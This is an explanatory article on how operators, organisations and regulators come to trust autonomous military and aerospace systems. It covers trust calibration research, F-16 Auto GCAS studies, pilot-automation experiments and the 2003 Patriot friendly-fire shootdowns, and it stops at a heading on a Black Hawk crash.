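# Trust in autonomous aerospace and defence systems: operators, organisations and regulators

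## Whose trust does an autonomous aircraft or weapon need, and trust in what?

An autonomous system chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a human command for each one. In aerospace and defence, such systems include uncrewed aircraft that plan their own routes, spacecraft that dock without a pilot, and weapons that search for a target after launch. They combine sensors, actuators, computers and software. Some of the software comes from machine learning, in which engineers fit a program to examples instead of writing out its rules. Nobody can check how the whole system will behave in every situation it may meet, so people who use it depend on it with incomplete knowledge. Trust here means a person's or an organisation's expectation that a system will behave as needed in a situation where its failure could harm them.

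An uncrewed aircraft needs the trust of many people before it flies a mission. In its study of autonomy, the Defense Science Board (2016), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, listed operators, commanders, designers, testers, policymakers, lawmakers and the American public. These people don't all need to trust the same thing. A pilot cares what the aircraft will do in the next minute, while a lawmaker, who will probably never see it fly, mostly has to decide whether to believe the Air Force.

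### Automation, autonomy and integration

Engineers distinguish automation from autonomy by how much of the work people specify in advance. Kropp and Renner's *Automation, Co-Agency, and Responsibility* defines automation as the predefined execution of tasks, and autonomy as the ability to reach certain goals independently under uncertainty. An autopilot that holds 10,000 feet is automated, while a jet that is ordered to search a stretch of coast and works out its own route around a storm on the way is autonomous.

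*Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (Krause, 2021), a review of UK policy, treats autonomy as a matter of degree that depends on at least three things: how people command the machine, which decisions they hand over to it, and how mature and reliable it is. The UK Ministry of Defence definition it cites is based on the ability to choose between several courses of action without depending on human oversight. That oversight may still be present, so a jet can be autonomous even while someone watches it the whole time.

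The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers military systems that act physically in the world and are "integrated systems, not limited to just hardware or software". It excludes decision aids that never move anything and automatic systems without complex rules. The hardware, software and people in an integrated system behave together in ways that no one can predict by examining each part separately. A jet's camera, image-recognition software, flight controls, radio link and the person at the other end of that link might each pass inspection, and the inspector would still not know what they will do together in bad weather.

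### Trust, reliance and calibration

Most of the vocabulary comes from research on automation. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. It treats reliance as behaviour, such as an operator leaving the system engaged.

Lee and See separate trust from reliance because people's actions have causes other than trust. The most cited definition at the time, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, made trust a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention, and some researchers equated trust with the risky act itself. Lee and See borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only if circumstances allow. An operator may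 trust the jet's search mode but not have time to switch it on, or distrust it but leave it on because she has three other things to do. A flight log that shows the mode engaged for nine-tenths of the sortie records reliance, but it is weak evidence of what anybody thought of the system.

Not everyone accepts this terminology. In *Trustworthy Autonomy and AI in Safety-Critical Domains*, Assaad summarises a June 2024 workshop of Australian defence, industry and academic participants, and complains that the lack of an agreed meaning of trust is holding up practical work. The distinction between attitude and behaviour is still worth keeping because the two often differ.

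Trustworthiness is how far the system deserves the expectation, whatever anyone believes about it. Lee and See picture a graph with the system's capability along one axis and the operator's trust along the other. On the diagonal the two match, and trust is calibrated. Above the diagonal lies overtrust, and below it distrust. They add two finer measures:

- *Resolution* is how sharply trust distinguishes levels of capability. Suppose one software release loses formation once in ten flights and the next loses it once in a thousand. A pilot who feels much the same about both has poor resolution.
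- *Specificity* is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A pilot with high specificity might trust the jet to hold formation and not to land in a crosswind, and might trust it less for the ten minutes in which someone is jamming its satellite navigation.

A pilot's trust in an autonomous system has to match how reliable the system is in the current conditions, because trust that is about right on average can still be badly wrong for ten minutes of a flight.

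Operators whose trust is badly calibrated may rely on automation too much or too little. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, call over-reliance misuse, and say that it can lead to failures of monitoring and to biased decisions. They call neglect or underuse disuse, and say that it is commonly caused by false alarms, which multiply when designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the hazard is. For example, if a hazard occurs on one flight in 1,000, and the alarm detects it every time but also goes off on 1 per cent of safe flights, about ten alarms in eleven are false. A sensible crew will start to ignore them.

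Parasuraman and Riley also use the term "abuse" for when designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effect on human performance. The operator is then left with whatever tasks were not automated. They note that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so an apparent pilot error may result from a design or management decision made years earlier.

### One uncrewed jet, three questions

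One example of an autonomous aircraft is an uncrewed jet that flies alongside a crewed fighter, like the collaborative combat aircraft the US Air Force is developing. The fighter pilot gives the jet a task, and the jet determines how to carry it out.

A pilot must decide whether to leave an autonomous system engaged given the current weather, the remaining fuel and an unreliable radio link. Under *Autonomous Horizons*, a vision document the U.S. Air Force released in 2015, the airman decides where and when to invoke autonomy by weighing trust, the ability to verify what the system is doing, the risk and the operational need. In limited cases where there is very little time or people are about to die, the system may take over by itself, as the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system does.

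The organisation decides whether to field the jet, for which missions, and who is responsible when something goes wrong. It has to judge what to expect over years from a fleet, its crews and maintainers, and the contractor who writes the updates. It bases these decisions on test reports and a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Autonomy makes responsibility harder to assign. With a crewed aircraft, an accident board can ask what the pilot did. The Department of Defense warns its testers that when a system acts physically without human control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester.

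A regulator asks whether the design meets a rule, which is a narrower question than whether anyone should trust the jet. A jet that met every rule could still be useless at finding anything, or dangerous in a way the rule-writers never thought of. Assaad makes the related point that the law requires assurance of safety for safety-critical systems but so far does not require assurance of trustworthiness.

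Outsiders often confuse the official papers produced by civil certification, military airworthiness approval and test and evaluation. Certification is a formal finding that a design meets the rules that apply to it, made by an authority that is neither the maker nor the customer, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration. Armed forces mostly approve their own aircraft. A military airworthiness approval is a finding that an aircraft in a given configuration is safe enough to fly within given limits. The service that grants it also wants the aircraft, and can accept a risk for military reasons. Neither finding establishes whether the aircraft can do its job. Test and evaluation measures that, first while engineers are still changing the system (developmental testing) and then in realistic use by its operators (operational testing). The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024)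 sets out operational testing procedures specific to AI-enabled and autonomous systems. A test report provides evidence but does not itself authorise anything. *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Alexander, 2023) describes the Pentagon's director of operational testing as the Secretary of Defense's senior adviser on the subject.

The pilot, the organisation and the regulator also see different evidence. Lee and See sort the grounds for trusting a machine into performance (what it does and has done), process (how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether people are using it within that intent). A pilot sees a good deal of the jet's performance on her own flights, but very little of its process. A certification engineer may examine the process in detail without ever watching a sortie.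 Whoever assigns the missions largely controls whether the jet serves its intended purpose, and a service can undermine a well-founded approval by using it for something else. Drawing on research on trust between people, Lee and See suggest that trust based on only one of these grounds tends to be fragile. By that standard, most people who have to trust the jet would have only fragile trust if they relied on their own evidence, so they need each other's.

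### How trust passes between levels

Operators constantly base their trust in a system on their trust in the organisations behind it. A pilot who has not read her jet's test reports relies on the jet because the Air Force issued it to her, and she trusts the Air Force to have checked it. Lee and See observe that people trust engineers because of the education and regulation behind the role, and hardly ever because they have assessed the particular engineer. Krause likewise says that trust in a system depends on trust in its inventor, its owner and the organisation that issues it.

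Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard (2024) heard this almost word for word in the ten hour-long interviews they held for *Trust equals less death* with people in UK defence and security, including pilots, army officers, engineers and analysts. "I trust something because I'm told to," said a man with 23 years in the air force, whose career had included test engineering and regulation. The less senior interviewees tended towards this sort of complete trust, while pilots tended to want to know that they could take control back. The interviews show that trust can pass down the chain of command, but not how common either attitude is, because there were only ten interviewees and a research director helped to recruit them.

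The closest study of how trust works comes from air traffic control. In *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) observed controllers at work in two UK operations rooms, then interviewed controllers to check that they had understood what they saw, and analysed the transcripts by theme. They describe three kinds of trust.

Interpersonal trust is controllers' trust in one another. They work in watches, groups that share shifts over long periods. A controller who knows a colleague's style will use shortcuts and leave some of the coordination implicit, but with someone newly qualified she spells out her intentions and works more formally. She can work with the newcomer at all because of institutional trust, which comes from knowing what training and validation he had to pass. Technological trust is trust in tools, such as software that predicts conflicts between aircraft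 from the clearances controllers have issued. Controllers learn from experience and from each other where a tool tends to go wrong. They check one tool against another, and they are trained never to rely solely on tools when making a decision.

The institution's assurance sets a starting level of trust, which daily contact then raises or lowers. The institution also keeps that assurance up to date, since UK controllers must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic or lose their validation. The evidence is thin in places. The paper runs to three pages and does not give the number of participants, though a full account is in preparation. The controllers were using existing tools, so what Procter and Rouncefield say about AI agents that might one day run a sector under supervision is projection. But the observed pattern is plausible, and it points to a weakness in the case of the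 jet. Controllers can correct the trust they inherit shift after shift, because they work with the same colleagues and tools. A fighter pilot might fly with the uncrewed jet only a few times a month, and its software might change between flights, so her trust would rest mostly on the institution's assurance.

### When confidence stands in for evidence

It is reasonable for operators, organisations and regulators to rely on each other's trust in a system, because no pilot could repeat the test programme and no regulator could fly every mission. But they make a mistake when they treat another group's confidence as a new observation of the machine.

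Suppose that the only serious trial of the jet's collision avoidance is one set of simulated encounters. The airworthiness authority reads the results and approves the jet. The Air Force assumes that an approved jet is ready, and fields it. Pilots assume that the system works because the jet has been fielded, and leave it engaged. A year later someone at headquarters notices that pilots hardly ever switch it off, and cites this to argue for a wider set of missions. Everyone is now confident, but the only serious trial is still the original set of simulated encounters. If a trial like that would let a dangerous design through one time in five, three independent trials of the same quality would all let it through only one time in 125, but three offices that accept the same trial would still let it through one time in five.

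Each of these readings is also wrong about what the other party meant. The authority found that the jet met its criteria, which may have barely covered a component that learned its behaviour from data. The commander who fielded the jet may have judged the risk high but worth taking, in which case a pilot who takes that decision to mean the jet is safe has misunderstood him. The pilots who left the system engaged may have been busy or under orders.

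People transfer distrust from one machine to another as easily as they transfer trust, and on even less evidence, which could keep a sound aircraft on the ground. One of the analysts Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard interviewed said there is always someone with a story about a satnav who concludes that he will not trust this machine either.

Another person's confidence in a system is evidence only to the extent that they saw it tested and would have rejected it if it had done badly. As part of its remedy, the Defense Science Board asked for trustworthiness to be established at design time, and also for systems that let humans judge at run time whether the machine is still operating reliably and within the limits of its competence, and act if it is not. A pilot with a display that helps her make this judgment has some evidence that did not come from headquarters, provided she has time to look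 at it.

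## How do pilots come to rely on a system that can take over the controls?

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, steers it clear and then returns control to the pilot. Fighter pilots are reluctant to give up control and can switch the system off, so its designers had to earn their trust. Researchers interviewed the engineers and test pilots before the system entered service, and operational pilots afterwards.

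Auto GCAS is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot doesn't notice the danger or can't avoid it in time. The pilot may have lost track of which way is up, or fainted under the acceleration of a hard turn, in which case a warning wouldn't help.

### The last second and a half

*Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, by Niedober, Ho and colleagues, describes how the system works. The navigation system locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain. The computer projects the flight path forward, builds a profile of the ground nearby and compares the two. If a collision is imminent, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and returns control to the pilot once the threat has passed. This is an example of runtime assurance, in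 which a simple monitor takes over from a controller that nobody can fully verify, in this case the pilot.

The designers of the collision avoidance system ranked their requirements: do no harm, do not impede, avoid collisions. The order makes sense because pilots had flown the F-16 for decades without the system, so if it caused crashes of its own or pulled the nose up in the middle of an attack, it could leave them worse off. A pilot who lost an attack that way would also be likely to turn the system off, and then it could not prevent any collisions. Pilots had already turned off older ground-warning systems because of needless alarms. In the mid-2000s, a study for a Pentagon safety council found that the rate of ground collisions had not changed despite many warning systems, and that only automatic recovery would let the fighter fleet meet its target of halving mishaps.

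To avoid impeding pilots, the engineers needed to know when a recovery counts as a nuisance. Earlier efforts had measured this by height above the ground, but the Auto GCAS team measured it in time. In flight tests in 1997, pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up by hand when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety at that moment, which helped the engineers tell whether the pilots had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. The engineers concluded that a recovery has to be aggressive, using much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre, and timely, starting no more than about 1.5 seconds before the point at which an aggressive recovery would only just clear the ground. At 450 knots, that is roughly 350 metres of flight.

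The engineers called this margin the nuisance budget. It had to cover every error in the terrain map, the aircraft's estimated position and the computer's prediction of the manoeuvre it would fly. If those errors had totalled more than 1.5 seconds, the system would have had to start the manoeuvre either so early that it annoyed pilots or so late that the aircraft might not clear the ground.

According to Niedober and colleagues, an alert pilot needs at least 2 seconds to react and consistently begin a proper recovery. A useful warning therefore has to come at least 2 seconds before the last possible moment to start recovering, but pilots regard a warning more than 1.5 seconds before that moment as a nuisance. Because no warning can meet both conditions, the engineers automated the recovery to eliminate the pilot's reaction time. This argument depends on the 1.5-second figure, which came from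 pilots deliberately flying at terrain they knew was there.

Pilots get one sign that a recovery is coming. Two chevrons move in from the sides of the head-up display, the transparent screen in front of the pilot, and meet when the recovery starts.

### What the engineers and test pilots thought

Niedober and colleagues surveyed 15 Auto GCAS engineers and interviewed 12 of them. When asked how much automation they would accept, 80 per cent chose level 7 on a ten-level scale, at which the computer does the whole job and then informs the human. When asked to guess what pilots would choose, 46 per cent said level 7. The researchers had asked test pilots the same question, and 65 per cent chose level 7. Niedober and colleagues take this as a sign that the engineers understood their users, but that reading is generous because more than half of the engineers guessed a different level.

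In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) studied 15 test pilots who had all flown with Auto GCAS and had a median of two and a half years' experience with it. They gave the pilots a questionnaire, interviewed each for 20 to 60 minutes, and looked for common themes in the transcripts. The pilots cared most that the system avoided false alarms. They also trusted it because they had seen it work reliably in tests, because the chevrons let them anticipate when it would act, and because they would have done the same wings-level pull-up themselves.

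However, Koltai, Ho and colleagues report in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that some pilots in the same case study thought the system would be good for their colleagues but that they didn't need it themselves. Three of the 15 said that having it would change the way they flew, and one pilot said that he had flown lower, and more comfortably, because of it. Pilots disagreed strongly about the chevrons. Some liked being able to pull up before the computer did, while others feared that people would use the chevrons to gauge how close to the ground they could get. There were also rumours that the system didn't work, one of which came from the crash of an aircraft that didn't have it.

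Both groups marked their trust on a version of Lee and See's graph of trust against capability. On average, the engineers began well below the diagonal and finished slightly below it, and the 11 pilots who completed the graph did much the same. The researchers interpret this as nearly calibrated trust with some healthy scepticism remaining. But the participants estimated the system's capability as well as their own trust, so a mark near the diagonal shows only that they thought their trust was justified, as people usually do. Measuring calibration requires a capability figure from a source other than the participants.

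Papers on the system cite a figure of 98 per cent for its effectiveness, but they describe it differently. Koltai and colleagues say the system was designed to prevent up to 98 per cent of historical incidents, whereas Niedober and colleagues mention tests showing that it will prevent a collision in 98 per cent of all cases. The historical incidents involved pilots who flew without the system. If pilots fly lower when they have it, they will get into different trouble, and the figure may not hold for them.

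Koltai and colleagues also concede that people who helped develop and test the system may have been inclined to like it. Both studies were done before ordinary squadrons began using the system.

### Operational pilots and the first saves

Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed operational US Air Force F-16 pilots in the first year of *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*. The abstract doesn't say how many pilots took part. The interviews covered how the pilots' opinions had developed, how well they understood the system, what stories they had heard about it and whether it had changed how they flew. The researchers used grounded theory, building their explanations from the interviews instead of testing a hypothesis fixed in advance. They concluded that pilots generally received the system well and trusted it appropriately. Reports of lives saved contributed to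 that trust, as did a habit of attributing faults to hardware, which preserves trust in the software whether or not that trust is warranted.

Two findings surprised the researchers. The first was that, according to the pilots, activations did not hurt reputation, which seems to mean the reputation of the pilot whose aircraft the system had saved. Koltai and colleagues had come across the idea that these crashes weed out weak pilots, and some decision makers still believed that good pilots don't crash. If an activation had marked a pilot as weak, pilots would have had a reason to switch the system off.

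The second surprise was that the chevrons could change how pilots flew on operations, as some test pilots had feared. Interviews can't establish how low anyone actually flew. Koltai and colleagues had proposed a better test, which would compare the altitudes of pilots flying a simulator with and without the chevrons.

Auto GCAS had saved four pilots by the late summer of 2016, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*. That confirmed count is a decade old, so the total is presumably higher now, and it includes no separate figure for aircraft. One of the four was an allied pilot who lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre that May. His case is strong evidence for the system, because an unconscious pilot could not have pulled up. However, a count of saves omits the aircraft that the system failed to save, and any crashes that happened because pilots flew lower, trusting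 the system to save them.

### One drone in four makes a mistake

A pilot who commands several uncrewed jets has to decide whether one jet's mistake is a reason to trust the others less. In 2009 Keller and Rice found that errors by one part of a system lowered people's trust in the reliable parts, an effect that researchers call contagion or pull-down. Mator and Piper describe an experiment to test whether the effect also occurs in experienced fighter pilots in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*.

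Each pilot sat in a cockpit simulator with four drones and flew six scenarios. Sometimes all four drones were of one type, and sometimes there were two of each. In four of the scenarios, one drone lagged behind the formation before correcting itself. The pilot had 20 seconds to report the error, after which a controller pointed it out over the headset. At the end of each scenario, the pilot picked one drone to strike a valuable ground target, which provided a behavioural measure of trust. The pilot also rated trust and mental effort on seven-point scales.

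Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, reports that among the 13 pilots in the published study, one drone's errors did not significantly reduce trust in the other three, contrary to what earlier work predicted. The faulty drone did demand more mental effort, and mixing drone types made no detectable difference. Joseph Lyons, who led the study, told Dolan that the sample was small and that other researchers needed to replicate the result.

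The study had 13 pilots, so finding no effect is weak evidence that there isn't one. The error was also mild, and the controller made sure that every pilot knew which drone had made it. A pilot on a real mission may know only that something in the formation went wrong.

If one of four drone jets lags, whether pilots should keep trusting the other three depends on the cause. A worn actuator would affect only that jet. But if software caused the lag and all four jets run the same software, the others will probably lag under the same conditions, and a pilot whose trust in them doesn't change is badly calibrated. Experienced pilots may be good at judging each drone separately and still not know whether they should.

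### When the automation asks first

Auto GCAS takes over without the pilot's consent. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a US Army technical report in the 2026 series, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested how much consent matters. Twenty-four Army aviators, with an average of about 2,590 flight hours, did four jobs at once on a desktop computer: watching warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a drifting circle on a target and balancing fuel between tanks. A program estimated their workload from the tasks on the screen, and when the estimate crossed a threshold, automation could take over one of the jobs. The automation did each job about as well as a novice, or slightly better.

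In the voluntary condition, a switch turned red to suggest automating a task, and the pilot decided whether to do so. In the forced condition, the computer took over the task and later returned it without giving the pilot a choice. In half the runs, a panel also displayed the workload estimate and the thresholds. Each pilot completed all four combinations, spending ten minutes on each.

| Average result | Forced, panel hidden | Voluntary, panel hidden | Forced, panel shown | Voluntary, panel shown |
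|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire rating of the automation's performance (1 to 7) | 3.87 | 4.14 | 4.03 | 4.24 |
| Looking time on the fuel task while it was automated (%) | 18.0 | 12.4 | 33.3 | 13.6 |
| Comprehension of the situation (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Anticipation of what would happen next (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

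The aviators' answers on the trust questionnaire hardly differed between conditions, but they spent more time watching the fuel task when the computer had taken it from them than when they had handed it over. Taken together, the trust measures differed between voluntary and forced handoffs (p = 0.002, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the type of handoff had no effect). Of the individual measures, only the time spent watching the fuel task remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and only narrowly (p = 0.049). The panel had no significant effect on trust.

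An operator who may lose or regain a task at any moment has to keep checking who is doing it, however good she thinks the automation is. This could also explain the longer looks at automated tasks that Vogl and colleagues treat as a sign of lower trust. The comprehension scores, which favour voluntary handoffs, have a similar weakness. One question was which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and people more easily remember handoffs they made themselves.

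The findings about the panel are harder to accept. Vogl and colleagues conclude that showing it raised workload and hurt both comprehension and anticipation, and they recommend hiding it by default. Their averages support only the finding about comprehension. Anticipation was much better with the panel shown, and so was multitasking efficiency, the measure with the largest effect in their workload analysis. Someone seems to have misread a sign after reversing some of the scales. The conclusions about trust are still usable because they agree with the averages for the handoff, but this experiment doesn't justify hiding a display.

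### An automated pilot for the whole mission

In a 2024 simulator study, *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues had an automated pilot fly the entire mission. They recruited 28 people aged 19 to 35 from their university and the surrounding area to play intelligence analysts on board the aircraft, identifying ships along a coast. The aircraft took damage whenever it was inside a zone around an enemy ship. In the basic mode, the automated pilot flew a fixed search pattern and the analyst had to steer it round the zones. In the other mode, it avoided the zones itself by making the smallest change to its planned controls that would keep it out of them.

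The avoidance mode reduced damage, mainly when there were many ships, but missions took longer. Results also varied less between participants. With many ships, the range covering the middle half of participants shrank from 0.163 to 0.057 on a 0-to-1 score that combined damage and time.

However, the analysts seemed to know less about what was going on in the avoidance mode. With many ships, 44.4 per cent answered a question about the situation correctly, compared with 70.3 per cent in the basic mode. Agbeyibor and colleagues think greater automation reduced the analysts' awareness. But the question in the avoidance mode may have been harder. Participants had to say which quarter of the search area had been emptiest, whereas in the basic mode they had to say how many red ships had appeared.

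When danger zones overlapped, the computer sometimes found no safe path. It then flew into the zone without warning, and the aircraft took damage unless the analyst took over. Agbeyibor and colleagues describe the failure to intervene as over-reliance. That is a little harsh, because participants had no alarm and a screen full of ships. Eye tracking would not have revealed the problem either, because participants looked at their station just as much in both modes.

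Participants who had seen a failure said they trusted the automated pilot less. In the interviews, most participants said that in real life they would let it handle general navigation but would be reluctant to trust it close to enemy ships. Their trust had become more specific, in Lee and See's sense, though for some this happened only after simulated damage.

### What questionnaires measure and behaviour doesn't

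A second Army experiment tested the link between stated trust and use. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, gave 17 military aviators a similar set of desktop tasks, with automation that was either 70 or 90 per cent reliable. They measured each aviator's general inclination to trust automation beforehand and trust in this system after each trial. General inclination predicted trust in the system, but neither predicted how much the aviators used it. The kind of task and the workload did predict use. Aviators handed over fast-changing tasks more often, and they were more likely to accept a prompt when they were busy. A sample of 17 is too small to rule out a modest link between trust and use, but the results suggest that asking crews whether they trust a system isn't enough to predict whether they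 will use it.

Questionnaires and interviews are still useful because they can reveal reasons that a flight log leaves out, and expectations about situations that haven't come up yet. Three test pilots told the researchers that Auto GCAS would change how they flew, which a 1-to-7 trust rating would not have recorded.

Auto GCAS acts so seldom that researchers also have very little behaviour to record. Pilots rely on it mostly by not touching a switch. An autonomous jet would produce much more data on when pilots accept its plans, override it or check on it, but each of those actions has several possible causes, as the Army gaze results show. Researchers can narrow down the causes by asking pilots about particular moments soon afterwards.

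### From a rare rescue to a whole flight

Some of the Auto GCAS experience should carry over to aircraft that fly themselves. Pilots will probably still dislike false alarms and prefer manoeuvres they would have chosen, however often the system acts. Test pilots told Koltai and colleagues that a good opinion of the engineers had raised their trust in the system before they flew with it, and there is no obvious reason for this to apply only to collision avoidance.

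The nuisance budget will be much harder to reproduce. The Auto GCAS engineers could ask pilots when they would pull up and get a single number, because every pilot wants to avoid hitting the ground and there are few ways to do it. But competent people disagree about how to search a coastline, and in the surveillance study a few participants kept overriding the automated pilot's search pattern because they preferred their own. No threshold in seconds would have satisfied them.

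Whether pilots accept being overruled may also depend on the situation. Vogl and colleagues recommend that automation should normally ask first, and reserve forced takeovers for emergencies such as an imminent collision. Auto GCAS may have won over pilots who value control highly because it takes over when they have run out of options and soon gives the aircraft back. The same pilots might well object if a computer took over the radio because it estimated that they were busy.

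Auto GCAS and an automated pilot differ most in what happens when they fail. If Auto GCAS does nothing, the pilot is no worse off than F-16 pilots were before they had it, provided she hasn't started to fly lower. She was already flying the aircraft and knows roughly where it is. When an automated pilot fails mid-mission, the person who has to take over has been doing something else, as the analysts in the simulator had. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) describes the same difficulty for fighters manoeuvred by an intelligent autopilot. The autopilot frees the pilot for other combat tasks, but she also has to watch it to make sure it is safe.

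Most F-16 pilots will presumably never need Auto GCAS to save them, so their trust in it rests on other people's tests and rescues. A pilot whose aircraft flies itself has more evidence, because she can watch the system work on every sortie. But after enough sorties that go well, she may stop monitoring it.

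## What happens when operators trust a system too much or too little?

A crew that trusts an automated weapon too much may let it fire at the wrong target, and a pilot who distrusts an automated aid may not use it when it could save her life. In a well-documented case of overtrust, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people. Some military researchers cite a 2015 helicopter crash in Florida as a case of undertrust, but the evidence that distrust caused it is weak. The Patriot shootdowns also cast doubt on the usual remedy of keeping a human in charge.

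### The Patriot's automatic mode

A Patriot battery tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and launches missiles at them. In 2003, two people in a van ran its engagements. In semi-automatic mode the battery fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars* that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of air defence systems, thinks the mode suited Safeguard because almost any risk of error is acceptable in a nuclear war. Patriot operates in lower and more crowded airspace, where a computer can more easily mistake one object for another.

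When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. Crews switched it on in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to handle each step of an engagement. After the war, the Army was proud of Patriot's record against Iraqi Scud missiles, although outside scientists soon disputed how many it had hit. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of automating air defence, but he says he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

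### How a battery came to shoot down a Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, two Royal Air Force Tornado jets were returning from Iraq to an air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent, at about 17,900 feet, when a Patriot missile hit it and killed the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) contains the British board of inquiry's findings.

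The Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the operators saw the symbol for one coming straight at them. The computer classified objects by flight profile and other characteristics, including whether they answered an identification signal. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a jet descending towards the base met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

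The identification friend or foe (IFF) system should have corrected the mistake. A battery sends a signal, and a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The battery's equipment for the encrypted version, Mode 4, was working, but the Tornado didn't reply. The board concluded that the aircraft's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. Ground crew had checked the equipment before engine start, but there is no firm evidence that it replied to any signal during the mission.

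All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board counted this as a contributory factor. However, if the Tornado's equipment had lost all power, it presumably would not have answered in Mode 1 either.

The board says the battery was operating "autonomously", meaning cut off from headquarters. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their battalion by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace. The board says the crew launched the missile but doesn't say which firing mode the battery was in, whereas Hawley blames reliance on automatic mode for both shootdowns. The Defense Science Board (2005), which reviewed Patriot's performance in the war, calls the operating protocol "largely automatic".

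The sources also differ on how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The two estimates may start from different moments.

The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They learned about generic threats but little about Iraq's weapons or how to recognise a false alarm. The British board believed that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. US Central Command found that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement and had fired in "perceived self-defense" (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

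### The order that fired at an F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired again. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the batteries could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

In April the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. Hawley says investigators later traced the false track to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only for them to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. As the Patriot missile neared the place where the ballistic missile should have been, it searched with its seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

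Central Command's investigation found that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook a jet for an Iraqi missile, according to a 2004 Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database. Their agreement was weak evidence that it was a missile, because groups that rely on the same kind of radar and software can easily make the same error.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he hadn't stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight and thinks the officer either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The standby rule had added a human decision, but the officer who made it didn't realise what his order would do.

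### Whose overtrust?

US and coalition Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. The Defense Science Board counts eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. But the coalition also flew about 41,000 aircraft sorties, over 4,000 for every enemy missile engaged. With so many friendly aircraft in view, even a very low error rate was likely to result in a death.

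US Patriot units fired on only 11 targets, and two of them were friendly aircraft. Only one of the 11 was taken for an anti-radiation missile, and it was the Tornado. Patriot's error rate looks low when measured per sortie, at about one friendly aircraft shot down for every 20,000 sorties. But an operator deciding whether to fire needs to know how many alarms are false, and the rate per sortie doesn't measure that.

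Nobody measured how much the Patriot crews trusted the system. They did what the Army had taught them, which they could have done without trusting it. There is stronger evidence that the Army itself trusted the system too much. Hawley reported in 2007 that operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying targets before the war, but that the developers had not fully fixed the problem and the trainers had not taught crews about it. Testers assumed that operators would compensate for the errors, but no one tested whether they could. Hawley traces the causes back to the designers and to what Parasuraman and Riley call the abuse of automation.

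Hawley had warned against automatic mode before the war, so he has reason to see the shootdowns as proof that he was right. Several of the British board's contributory factors, such as the faulty IFF and the routes that took aircraft near Patriot batteries, have nothing to do with trust. But the Army's own inquiry also criticised the crews' training for emphasising "rote drills" at the expense of judgment. According to a 2003 Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had let some of the skills needed to track other aircraft atrophy.

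### Did distrust cause the Black Hawk crash?

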